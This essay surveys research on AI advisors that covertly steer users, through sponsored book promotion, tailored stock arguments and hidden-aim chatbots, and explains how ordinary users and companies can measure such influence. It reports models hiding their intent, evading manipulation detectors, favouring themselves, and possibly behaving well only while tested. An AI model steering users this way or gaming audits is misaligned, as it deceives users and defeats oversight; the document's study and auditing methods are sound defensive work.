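The question about endorsement comes from Allen Wood's definition of manipulation, which Susser and colleagues quote and partly accept. Wood says manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they considered the matter clearly and without error. Unlike the other questions, this one allows for influence that people welcome. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. She may be grateful later. Similarly, the daughter might ask an assistant to nag her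 until she phones her father every Sunday.

But people can easily confuse endorsing an influence with being happy about the result. If her father settles in well, the daughter will probably approve of whatever led her to choose the home. She should ask whether she would want the assistant to treat her the same way when she makes her next decision, before she knows how it will turn out.

Reflection doesn't protect her if the advisor has shaped the standards she reflects with. Suppose she has talked to the assistant most evenings for a year, and it has always described safety as something loving children provide and independence as a risk they have to manage. When she considers whether its influence was fair, she gives safety and independence the weight she learned from it, and she approves. The more it has changed her, the more likely she is to approve. Philosophers debating free will discuss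 an extreme case in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, but here a change in how she weighs two considerations would be enough. The earring's wearers may have been in a similar position, since none of them regretted following its advice.

She can't reject every standard that other people have influenced, because her parents, teachers and friends helped to form all of them. She may also have learned something during the year, such as how badly a fall can end. But she can write down what matters to her before she starts using the assistant, and read it again a year later. If her priorities have changed, she can try to work out why. A fact she has checked or a visit to a friend in a care home is a good reason to change her mind, but hearing the same phrase two hundred times is not. She could also explain the change to someone who knows her well and hasn't spent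 the year talking to the same assistant, and see whether they find it convincing.

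## Whether people notice that they are being steered

The daughter will question the care-home assistant's advice only if something makes her suspicious. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested how often people become suspicious. They gave a chatbot a hidden aim, had people ask it for advice, and recorded what those people chose and whether they noticed anything odd. Choices and suspicion have to be measured separately, because someone can recognise an attempt to steer her and still go along with it, or reject the advice without noticing anything.

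### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A random fifth of the books displayed were treated as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other versions, it was instructed to persuade participants to choose a sponsored book.

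| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Neither listing the sponsored books first nor replacing the search page with a conversation had much effect on how often people chose one, compared with the 20% expected if they had picked at random. Persuasion had a large effect. The five models did not differ significantly, which suggests that a shop could get similar results with any of them.

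After choosing, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, named them. Detection accuracy was the share of the named books that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported a bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its intent, those figures were 14.6% and 68%. The scores are low mainly because most people suspected nothing, since those who did suspect a bias usually named sponsored books.

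Some people suspect bias even in a neutral chatbot, and some choose a sponsored book without any persuasion, so the neutral chatbot's results serve as a baseline for both. The published figures imply that about 10% of its users reported a bias and 27% chose a sponsored book. Compared with this baseline, the chatbot that hid its intent raised the share choosing sponsored books by 14 percentage points, but the share reporting a bias by only 5. The chatbot that had no instructions to hide anything raised these shares by 34 and 13 points.

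Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers next revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. Among people who had used a persuading chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly six in seven of those who had kept it the first time kept it again. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people.

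More modest explanations are possible. At this stage participants could swap the book only for a dollar, not for another book. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others, whereas a shop would promote the books that earn it the most. Most participants also preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash when offered two dollars. People who care so little about a choice are easy to steer and have little reason to watch for steering. They might be more careful with a choice that matters more to them, such as a care home.

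### Telling people in advance

In the labelled version, participants learned before they started that the chatbot would promote some products, and every promoted book carried the word "Sponsored". The share who chose a promoted book was 55.5%, compared with 61.2% in the unlabelled version. That difference could easily be chance, but going by the published margins of error, the labels' true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a rise of 1. Even a 12-point drop would leave the promoting chatbot far more effective than the neutral one. This comparison is also less reliable than the others, because the researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants.

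Detection accuracy reached only 35.1% even when labels identified the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that disclosed promotion doesn't count as bias. If so, the question about bias underestimates how many people knew about the promotion, and the result with labels is an even clearer case of people knowing about an influence without resisting it.

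A shopper can learn from a label that somebody has paid to promote a book, but not which of the chatbot's reasons she would have heard without the payment, or what the chatbot would have said about the other books.

### Advisors that get the same ratings

People might feel uneasy about an advisor that steers them and rate it lower. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI advisor and ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks that a sensible investor could rank in any order, and assigned the advisor one of the six possible orders in advance. For half of the participants, the advisor framed its arguments to suit their values and background, without changing its recommendation or evidence.

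Of the 120 people who heard tailored arguments, 71 reconsidered their ranking, compared with 42 of the other 120. Those who heard tailored arguments also tended to move their ranking further toward the advisor's. Yet the two groups showed no detectable difference in how correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable they rated the advisor. Matching the advisor's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on decisions.

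These participants noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced, but this did not change their opinion of the advisor. Rahman and colleagues cite another experiment in which tailored messages stayed more persuasive even when people knew about the tailoring, but also studies of political messages in which tailoring added nothing. People who started far from the advisor's ranking moved toward it the most, while judging its advice less correct. They moved more partly because someone who already agrees with an advisor cannot move any closer.

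In the book experiment, too, people were more satisfied with a chatbot than with the search page, including when the chatbot was persuading them to take a sponsored book. A company that monitors only trust and satisfaction could therefore miss a large change in what its users choose. Asking users how much the advisor influenced them may work better. However, the stock experiment had 240 participants and could have missed small changes in the ratings. Because no ranking was wrong, the people who changed theirs did not necessarily make a mistake.

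### What software can find in the text

If people notice so little, software could check the conversation for steering instead. The nine Google DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues show why this is difficult. Participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving their view in one direction, while the others read cards that favoured one side. In one version, the model had only this goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone, and in the other it was also instructed to use manipulative cues.

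The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched. (The percentages come from the published counts and odds ratios.)

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was most effective on investments, where it also made people more willing to stake a bonus on their choice. About 61% did so after a conversation, compared with 52% after reading the cards. The model was least effective on supplements, perhaps partly because the cards for those were unusually persuasive. They imitated reviews by people who had tried the product.

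Participants did not generally see the model as working against them. After talking about investments, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.8, whether or not the model had instructions to use manipulative cues. For supplements, the average was between 2.7 and 3.0, so people were more sceptical where the model was less effective, though they also found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic.

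Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and supplements, for example, they were less likely to become more convinced of a view they already leaned toward, but more likely to commit money. These comparisons combine the conversations with the cards, so they show that people in different countries respond differently to one-sided material, but not that the model itself worked better in one country. Even so, results from testing an assistant only on Americans may not apply in India.

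Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model count the manipulative cues in the conversations about policy. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions changed about the same number of minds. Some kinds of cue were associated with less change than usual, but that does not prove that they backfire, because a model may use more of them on people who are already resisting.

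Suppose a tool scans conversations of five replies each and never misses a cue. If cues appear independently from one reply to the next, the tool would flag 84% of the conversations in which the model had instructions to use them, but only 37% of those in which it had just the goal. It would miss almost two thirds of the latter, even though the model was nearly as persuasive in them. The tool could still help someone find out what an advisor's owner has told it to do, because a model that uses such cues in a third of its replies has probably been instructed to. But finding no cues would be poor evidence that a conversation had not influenced the user's views.

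In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) compared existing detection methods with real changes of mind. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim that was either harmful or beneficial to the user. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone moved toward the belief it favoured.

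The researchers then scored every conversation with prompts from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14, where 1 would be perfect). Asking a model directly to predict each person's new rating worked better, but the best model's typical error was still about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone.

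Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors' task is to find manipulative language, not to predict its effect, and that they are not failing at that task. Beliefs also shifted in conversations without a hidden aim, so some of the movement had nothing to do with manipulation. But the result agrees with the Google DeepMind studies and with an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Shen and colleagues cite. In that experiment, models with only a hidden aim were nearly as effective as models that also had explicit psychological strategies.

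Sometimes the text may contain nothing suspicious. Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual information in the replies affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did. They also cite evidence that AI models can be more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. Someone who has learned to deal with salespeople may watch for flattery and pressure, but an advisor that just supplies facts supporting one side would give her little reason to be on her guard.

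### From paid volunteers to ordinary users

In all these experiments, the models steered people because researchers had told them to. The results show what an assistant's owner could do, but not how often owners do it or whether a model would start steering people without being told to. Most of the models now have successors, which may be more persuasive or refuse such instructions more often.

The paid volunteers in these studies were in some ways less protected than ordinary users. Salvi and colleagues asked theirs not to look up the books online, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let theirs leave the browser window. The daughter can read inspection reports or phone her brother, and she has much more reason to be careful than someone earning two dollars for an eleven-minute task. But she may be tired and frightened, and a real company could choose what to promote to her far better than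 a random draw did.

Each participant had only one short session. Over a year, people may come to trust an assistant more or learn what it tends to promote. The researchers also measured beliefs straight after the conversation, when people may still have been repeating what they had just heard. However, Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction lasted for two months.

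### Warnings during the conversation

A warning might help people recognise manipulation, resist it, or both. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. In the paper's own trial, one kind of warning helped people resist manipulation but did not make them better at recognising it.

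In one study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them in ten of its 28 replies, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand, and participants made a decision after each of the ten. They could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but four in five flagged none of the ten.

For some participants, a separate AI model checked each of the chatbot's replies for manipulation. When it detected any, an animated dog beside the chat barked and displayed a question to make them think again, which they could dismiss. These participants followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, while those without help followed 71.7%. In one decision, the chatbot favoured the more expensive and lower-rated of two Paris hotels. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dog.

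Yet the people with the dog flagged hardly more replies than those without help, and they did not report more manipulation afterwards. They may have seen no point in flagging a reply the dog had already barked at, but this would not explain their answers afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a similar gap between flagging replies and resisting suggestions in the trial as a whole. Participants who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged somewhat more replies but followed about as many suggestions. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human memories and feelings most often, at 14%, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them.

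Two other groups read about manipulation before they started, and a third group had to type an answer to each warning before continuing. These three groups followed between 59% and 63% of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from the rates for people who had no help or who could dismiss the warnings. With 30 people in each group, the trial was too small to show which kind of warning works best.

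These figures also don't show that the dog made people more discerning. It barked about 13 times per participant, and about four of those barks were at replies in which the researchers had planned no manipulation. When two of the researchers read a sample of such replies, each found manipulation in only 2% of them, so most of the four were probably false alarms. Someone who hears a bark at nearly half of the replies may simply trust the chatbot less and reject its good suggestions too.

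Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested more detailed warnings. In their trial, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After its third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply, and clicking it showed the manipulative passage, how it might affect the reader and which aim it served. In earlier interviews, the researchers had found that users read short tags but mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the conversation.

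People who saw these warnings shifted their beliefs 78% less toward the chatbot's aim than people who saw none. They also judged the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical and reliable. In this trial, recognising the manipulation and resisting it went together. One reason may be that the warnings described the chatbot's aim in more detail than the "Sponsored" labels or the barking dog did. But some participants may also have reported a smaller change because they had just read that the chatbot was manipulating them.

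The warnings also relied on information that an outside tool would not have. The chatbot planned each reply before writing it, and the tags came directly from its plan. Smith and colleagues had tried to produce the tags from the conversation alone, but when two of them labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other. An AI classifier agreed with them little more often than chance would predict. The dog's detector did much better, probably because its targets were fairly clear examples of five known types, whereas Smith and colleagues had deliberately made their chatbot subtle.

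Everyone in this trial talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would reject an honest advisor with a few mistaken warning tags. Warnings this accurate could come only from someone who can see what the chatbot is trying to do, such as its owner or an auditor with access to its instructions. The owner of a care-home assistant has little reason to provide them. The daughter sees only the answers, and even with a good scanner she could learn little about whether they are changing what she chooses.

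## How to measure influence that nobody notices

An assistant has influenced a person's choice if she would have chosen differently without it. Nobody can observe what she would have chosen, so she has to compare her actual choices with a substitute. In the book-choice experiment, the substitute was the choices of people who used the neutral chatbot.

Counting how often someone follows advice is not enough to measure its influence, because the count doesn't distinguish people who relied on the advice from people whose own judgement happened to agree with it (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). For example, a user may agree with her assistant nine times in ten even though it has never changed her mind.

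In an invented example, a company's travel manager books about three hotel rooms a week with the help of an AI assistant. For each trip she shortlists five hotels that fit the company's rules, and the assistant recommends one. Every shortlist includes one hotel from the same chain, which she suspects pays the assistant's owner. She can look for an influence on her bookings in five ways, described here from cheapest to most expensive.

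### Write down an answer first

Before she opens the assistant, the manager writes down which hotel she would book and how sure she is. This takes a minute. After a few months she can look at the trips on which she and the assistant disagreed at first, and work out on what share of them she switched to its hotel. Researchers call this the switch fraction. For numerical answers they use the weight of advice, which is

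(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If she planned to spend £120 a night, the assistant suggested £180 and she settled on £150, the weight of advice is 0.5.

Rahman and colleagues applied the same idea to rankings of three stocks, adding up how many places each stock would have to move to turn one ranking into another. If someone ranks the stocks B, A, C and the advisor argues for A, B, C, she starts two places away and moves two places if she adopts its ranking. The researchers had the advisor argue for each possible ranking equally often, so the merits of a particular stock could not explain a general movement toward the advisor. The travel manager can't rule out merit this way, because her assistant chooses what to recommend and may recommend the chain's hotel for its quality.

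Her confidence ratings reveal effects that the count leaves out. If she gives up a hotel she was 90% sure of, the advice has had more effect than if she gives up a guess. If she keeps her hotel and becomes much surer of it, the assistant has changed how hard she will look for alternatives.

But a switch doesn't show that the advice was biased, since the assistant may have told her that her first choice was next to a building site. The direction of the switches is more informative. If she switched to the chain on fifteen trips and away from it on two, she has something to investigate. Even so, people change their minds when they simply look again. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) objects to simple before-and-after comparisons because practice, time and experience change people with or without AI. So on some trips the manager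 could write down a second answer an hour later, without consulting the assistant, and see how often she switches.

The method works best with a single recommendation. In a long conversation, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a user may accept the assistant's argument but reject its recommendation, or adopt its way of describing the problem. If the assistant helps draw up the shortlist, it has influenced the choice before there is an answer to compare.

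### Swap the names

The manager can also test the assistant without booking anything. She takes old shortlists, removes every trace of the hotels' names, randomly assigns the five names to the five descriptions, and asks the assistant to choose. If the names make no difference, it should pick the hotel with the chain's name one time in five, however good or bad the chain's real hotels are. Random assignment gives her a baseline she would otherwise have to guess.

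*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) used a careful version of this test on AI agents that choose between search results. It paired results from different sources that had been judged, without knowledge of the source, to meet exactly the same requirements. A neutral phrase replaced the sources' names in the text, so the source appeared only in the address line. The agents saw each pair four times, with the true sources and with the sources swapped, in both orders, so neither content nor position could explain a preference for one name. They could not run a new search during the test. The manager should switch off web search too, or the assistant may look up the hotel and find that the description is false.

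The manager should choose shortlists on which the five hotels are about equally good. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), language models compared real brands with invented ones. The models favored the real brands when the products looked the same, but recommended them in only 1.7% to 4.6% of cases when the invented brand had better specifications. If the manager tested only lists with one outstanding hotel, she might find no tilt even though the chain wins most of the close decisions.

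A single swap proves very little, because the recommendation may change even when the question doesn't. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to popular AI systems three times each. On average, only 18% of the products named in two ChatGPT answers to the same question appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for the AI summaries in Google's search results. These figures are somewhat too low, because two names for the same phone counted as two products. Even so, ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as from Google's summaries. The manager has to repeat each version several times before she can attribute a difference to the names.

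A user who tests an assistant for hidden influence should test the version she uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT's website and, a fraction of a second later, to OpenAI's API, which programmers use to access its models. On average, only 12% of the websites cited in either answer appeared in both. The two may not have been running identical models, so the comparison can't show why the citations differed. But an auditor who tests only the API can't assume that customers see the same advice.

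The manager should also describe herself the same way each time. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) found that changing who appeared to be asking was enough to change the recommended brands, mostly among mid-market ones.

An AI advisor may favor itself when asked which AI product to buy. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested for this by changing which model a system identified as, then asking it how safe a chatbot built on one of these models was. A buyer could similarly hide the developers' names before asking an assistant to compare AI products.

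A swap test measures only what the assistant recommends, and the manager may book something else. It also misses any bias that doesn't depend on the name. If all the chain's hotels have a gym and the assistant overvalues gyms, the chain will get more bookings than it should, and randomly assigning the names won't reveal it. A name can also provide accurate information that the description leaves out. For example, the assistant may prefer the chain because its rooms are reliably clean.

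### Use advisors from different developers

The manager could subscribe to a second assistant and choose at random which one to consult for each trip. She has to make the random choice before she looks at the trip's details. Otherwise she may take the difficult trips to the assistant she trusts more, and the two sets of bookings will differ for that reason.

This procedure measures what she books, which the swap test cannot do. If she books the chain on 40% of trips with one assistant and 20% with the other, the choice of assistant affects her bookings. She still can't tell whether the first assistant favours the chain or the second avoids it. The difference may also have nothing to do with payments. In 77% of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' comparisons, ChatGPT and Gemini cited no website in common when answering the same question, so two assistants may disagree about hotels because they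 draw on different reviews.

What she learns from one assistant can also affect what she does with the other. If the first has praised the chain's breakfasts for a month, she may book the chain even when the second recommends a different hotel, and the difference between the assistants will look smaller than it is.

### Withhold the advice at random

The manager could book a random share of trips without any advice. This gives her the most direct comparison between choices with and without the assistant, but she loses its help on those trips. That loss is acceptable for hotels, but the hospital pharmacists could not randomly withhold warnings about dangerous drug combinations.

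Somebody should record what the assistant would have recommended on the trips where it was silent. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that this is possible if the system keeps running in the background with its output hidden. The manager can then look only at the trips where the assistant chose the chain, whether or not she saw the recommendation. If she books the chain on 60% of these trips when she sees the recommendation and on 25% when she doesn't, the advice raised the chain's share of them by 35 percentage points.

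A trip booked without advice isn't free of the assistant's influence if she used it the day before. Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects that ordinary trials tend to mix up. They define these effects for the quality of decisions, but the definitions also work for the chain's share of bookings. Suppose that after six months the chain's share is 20% among bookers who have never had the assistant, 28% among those who see its advice for the first time, 40% among those who have had it all along, and 32% among those who have just lost it.

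- The immediate effect is 8 points, from 20% to 28%. It is the effect of seeing the advice for the first time.
- The habituation effect is 12 points, from 28% to 40%. It comes from having had the advice on every earlier trip.
- The global effect is 20 points, from 20% to 40%, and is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect is 12 points, from 20% to 32%. It is what remains when somebody who has been using the assistant has to decide without it.

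If a booker had always used the assistant except on a few random trips, she would compare 40% with about 32%. She would conclude that the assistant had moved 8% of bookings, when the true figure was 20%.

The estimate can be wrong even if nothing carries over to the decisions without advice. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people follow advice more often the more of it they have received. A trial that withholds half of the advice slows this habit and detects only half of the growth in reliance, however long it runs. In another model, people grow tired of mistaken alerts and begin to ignore them, so the trial overestimates how effective constant advice would be. Withholding only a tenth of the advice reduces these errors, but the manager would need at least twice as many trips in total because the group without advice would be small.

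Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people always receive advice, some never do, and others start or stop on staggered dates. On any given date, researchers can then compare someone who is seeing the advice for the first time with someone who has had it for months. But the design needs many people. In their simulations of growing reliance, it had a smaller overall error than random withholding from about 175 decision-makers when reliance was strong, and only from about 3,700 when it was weak. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, just 51 addressed how people adapt to repeated advice. Their method also assumes that the system stays the same, and they acknowledge that this doesn't hold for language models that learn a user's preferences.

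The gaps may change how people treat the advice they do get. A user might assume that an assistant that sometimes withholds advice is more reliable when it gives some. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) designed an experiment to test this. Participants made eight decisions, and for one group the AI withheld its advice on some of the first six. Both groups then received identical advice on the last two, so that the researchers could compare how readily each group accepted it. The researchers told participants in advance whether the AI might withhold advice, and the paper treats this announcement and the gaps as a single intervention. The travel manager should also tell her staff that a random number decides when the assistant is silent, so that they don't infer anything from the gaps.

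### Compare pooled records with a baseline

A large company can use thousands of past bookings to compare the chain's share before and after the assistant arrived, or between offices that have the assistant and offices that don't. No one has to go without the assistant's advice, but the company needs records of the shortlists as well as the bookings. Otherwise, a rise in the chain's share may only mean that the chain opened more hotels.

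Prices and fashions also change, so it is better to compare how much the chain's share changed in offices with and without the assistant. If the share rose from 20% to 24% in offices with the assistant, and from 20% to 22% in the others over the same period, the assistant may account for the extra 2 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups of offices are otherwise alike, but the assistant was not assigned to offices at random. The offices that adopted it first may, for example, have more staff who like chain hotels.

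The assistant can also change the comparison group. Employees without it may copy colleagues who have it, or use the same assistant at home. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that when the gap between two groups shrinks, either group may have changed. If the chain's share stays at 40% among users and rises from 20% to 30% among everyone else, the gap halves even though the assistant still influences users as much as before.

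The assistant's owner usually has the best records. Outsiders may get access to more of them in Europe. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The law requires companies whose services have this status to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, among other duties.

### How many decisions it takes

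How large a tilt the manager can find depends on how many decisions she has. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a tilt that exists. If she knows the baseline share p₀ and wants to detect a rise to p₁, she needs about

n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

decisions. For a rise from 20% to 40%, this is (1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.2, or about 6, and the square of that is about 36. The size of the rise is in the denominator and the formula squares it, so a tilt one tenth as large takes nearly a hundred times as many decisions.

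| Chain's share rises from 20% to | Decisions needed with a known baseline | Decisions needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 81 |
| 30% | 140 | 290 |
| 25% | 530 | 1,090 |
| 22% | 3,200 | 6,500 |

The right-hand column applies when the manager has to estimate the baseline from a comparison group, such as trips without advice. Both shares are then uncertain, so she needs about four times as many decisions in total.

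In a swap test with 36 random deals, she could treat twelve or more wins for the chain's name as a sign of a tilt. If the names made no difference, she would see this about 4% of the time. If the chain's true share of wins was 40%, she would see it about 84% of the time. But if the true share was 25%, she would miss the tilt five times in six, so fewer than twelve wins would rule out only a large tilt.

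With real bookings and a comparison group, she needs 162 trips to detect a rise to 40%, which takes her about a year. To detect a rise to 22%, she would need 13,000 trips, which would take more than eighty years. A company that makes 50,000 bookings a year could detect the smaller rise in a few months. It has good reason to look, because at £150 a booking, a rise of 2 percentage points sends the chain an extra £150,000 a year, and no single employee would notice it.

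The manager can ask the assistant thousands of questions more easily than she can book thousands of rooms. But repeated answers to the same question tend to be similar, so they contain less information than the same number of answers to different questions. If she runs ten shortlists twenty times each, and the correlation between answers to the same list is 0.5, her 200 answers give her about as much information as 19 independent ones. She would learn more from running 36 different shortlists once each. Professional audits face the same problem. After adjusting for the similarity between answers to the same prompt, *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* could no longer firmly establish which of the two most affected model versions changed its brand recommendations more.

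### How a test can go wrong

The manager already suspected one chain. Most users wouldn't know what to look for, because an assistant might favour large hotels, hotels with long descriptions or hotels that pay for advertising. If the manager searches her records for anything unusual, she will probably find something. Suppose she tests twenty chains, none of which the assistant favours, with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

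The manager can demand stronger evidence by lowering the risk of a false alarm to 0.25% for each chain, which keeps the total risk below 5%. With a known baseline, she would then need about 66 decisions per chain, instead of 36, to find a rise to 40%. Or she can search half of her records for a suspicious pattern and test only that pattern on the other half. *Source Preference in the Wild* similarly used the agents' ordinary choices to infer which sources each model favoured, then swapped those sources. However, it inferred the preferences from all of its data and took the pairs for the swaps from the same requests, so the second step was less independent than a test on new requests. The manager should also decide in advance how many trips to include. If she checks the result after every booking and stops as soon as it looks significant, the risk of a false alarm will be well above 5%.

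Comparing assistants won't reveal a bias they all share. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues asked models from three developers more than 2,000 questions on ten topics in commerce and culture. Gemini and GPT, both developed in the United States, markedly favoured American brands and other American entities. DeepSeek, developed in China, was more balanced but still had detectable preferences. To detect a shared bias, the manager needs a baseline from outside the assistants, such as bookings made without advice or names assigned at random.

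The answer she writes down before consulting the assistant may also reflect its earlier advice. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vicente and colleagues with 86 medical students. Some of them practised diagnosis with a simulated AI that was right on most cases but consistently wrong on one type of difficult case. When they later worked without it, they repeated its mistake, although they did slightly better on other cases. A before-and-after comparison at that point would have missed the influence, because the students' own answers already contained the error. (Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat the result as an illustration, since the published tests counted several answers by one student as if they were independent.)

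The manager's first answers may drift in the same way. If she comes to like the chain, she will give it as her first answer, switch less often, and appear less influenced over time. She could compare her present choices with shortlists she filled in before she had the assistant, or ask a colleague who has never used it to fill in some of the same lists. Her opinion of the assistant may also change over this period. *Tailored to you* (2026), which surveyed users every day, found that prolonged use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close an AI system seemed. A test in her first week may therefore be a poor guide to the assistant's influence over her first year.

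An assistant that detects a test can behave well until the test ends, so the test questions should look like the user's ordinary ones.

### A tilt and an intention

Suppose the chain's name wins 15 of the 36 random deals. If the names made no difference, a result this high would happen about once in 400 such tests. The manager has good evidence that the name affects the recommendation, but no evidence that anyone intended it to.

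The models in *Incumbent Advantage* preferred familiar brands even without a sponsor. Their training data may have contained more text about those brands, or more praise. The American tilt that Rienecker and colleagues found could have a similar origin, and their comparison of recommendations can't show whether any developer intended it. The chain may simply have a good reputation. The swap test would give the same result under each of these explanations, none of which requires a payment.

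Evidence of an aim has to come from somewhere else. A contract between the chain and the assistant's owner would be strong evidence, and so would hidden instructions to recommend the chain. Reputation is a poor explanation if the tilt began in the month the chain started to pay commission and exists only in countries where it pays. A case can also fall in between, such as when the owner discovers that an accidental tilt is profitable and decides not to correct it.

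For most bookings, the manager doesn't need to know whether the bias is deliberate. If the chain's rooms cost £20 more than equally good ones, her company loses the same amount either way. Intent matters more for what happens next. An accidental bias will probably stay the same until the next update, so she can correct for it. An owner who wants the chain to get the bookings may find another way to promote it after customers learn to hide the hotel names.

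### After a positive result

The manager should first repeat the test on new shortlists. People tend to act on results that passed the threshold partly by chance, so a first estimate is often too high. It is also imprecise, since 12 wins in 36 are compatible with a true share of about 20% to 50%.

If the advice still favours the chain, she should work out whether following it leaves her worse off. She can compare the prices and travellers' ratings of the chain's hotels with those of the hotels she would otherwise have booked. If they are about equal, she may reasonably go on as before. If the chain's hotels are more expensive or worse, she can remove the hotel names before she asks for a recommendation and put them back when she books.

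Changing the question may also be enough. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve language models. Adding about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's request removed the effect of sponsorship in every model. According to the paper, though, educating users is unlikely to solve the problem when the sponsored product is harmful. Asking for a table probably helps because it makes the assistant set out the options side by side. But a table can still leave out a column that matters, such as the cancellation fee, so the manager should choose the columns herself and then run the swap test again.

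She may also want to report her findings to the owner, a consumer organisation or a regulator, who may be able to see the instructions and contracts that she cannot. Her report will be more useful if she has kept the exact wording of her questions, the dates, screenshots of the version customers use, and every result, including those that showed no tilt. She should keep some of her shortlists private so that, if the owner announces a correction, she can check whether it works on cases the owner has never seen.

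## How to notice that deference is becoming entrenched

All of the travel manager's tests need somebody who can still choose a hotel without the assistant. If she loses that ability, or no longer bothers to use it, she will keep following the advice even if it gets worse, and she will lose time and make mistakes if she tries to stop. Her deference has then become entrenched, which can easily happen when an advisor is doing well.

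### How good advice weakens checking

Suppose the claims handler's AI system consistently gets 50 claims in every 1,000 wrong. (The figures are invented.) In her first month with it, she checks 600 of its answers against the policy and catches 80% of the mistakes among them. Nearly everything she checks turns out to be right, so she checks less. Because she reads fewer policies, she slowly forgets what the exclusions say. A year later, she catches only half of the mistakes in the answers she still checks.

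| Per 1,000 claims | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers she checks | 600 | 200 |
| Mistakes among those answers | 30 | 10 |
| Mistakes she catches | 24 | 5 |
| Mistakes that reach policyholders | 26 | 45 |
| Error rate she would calculate from her checks | 4% | 2.5% |

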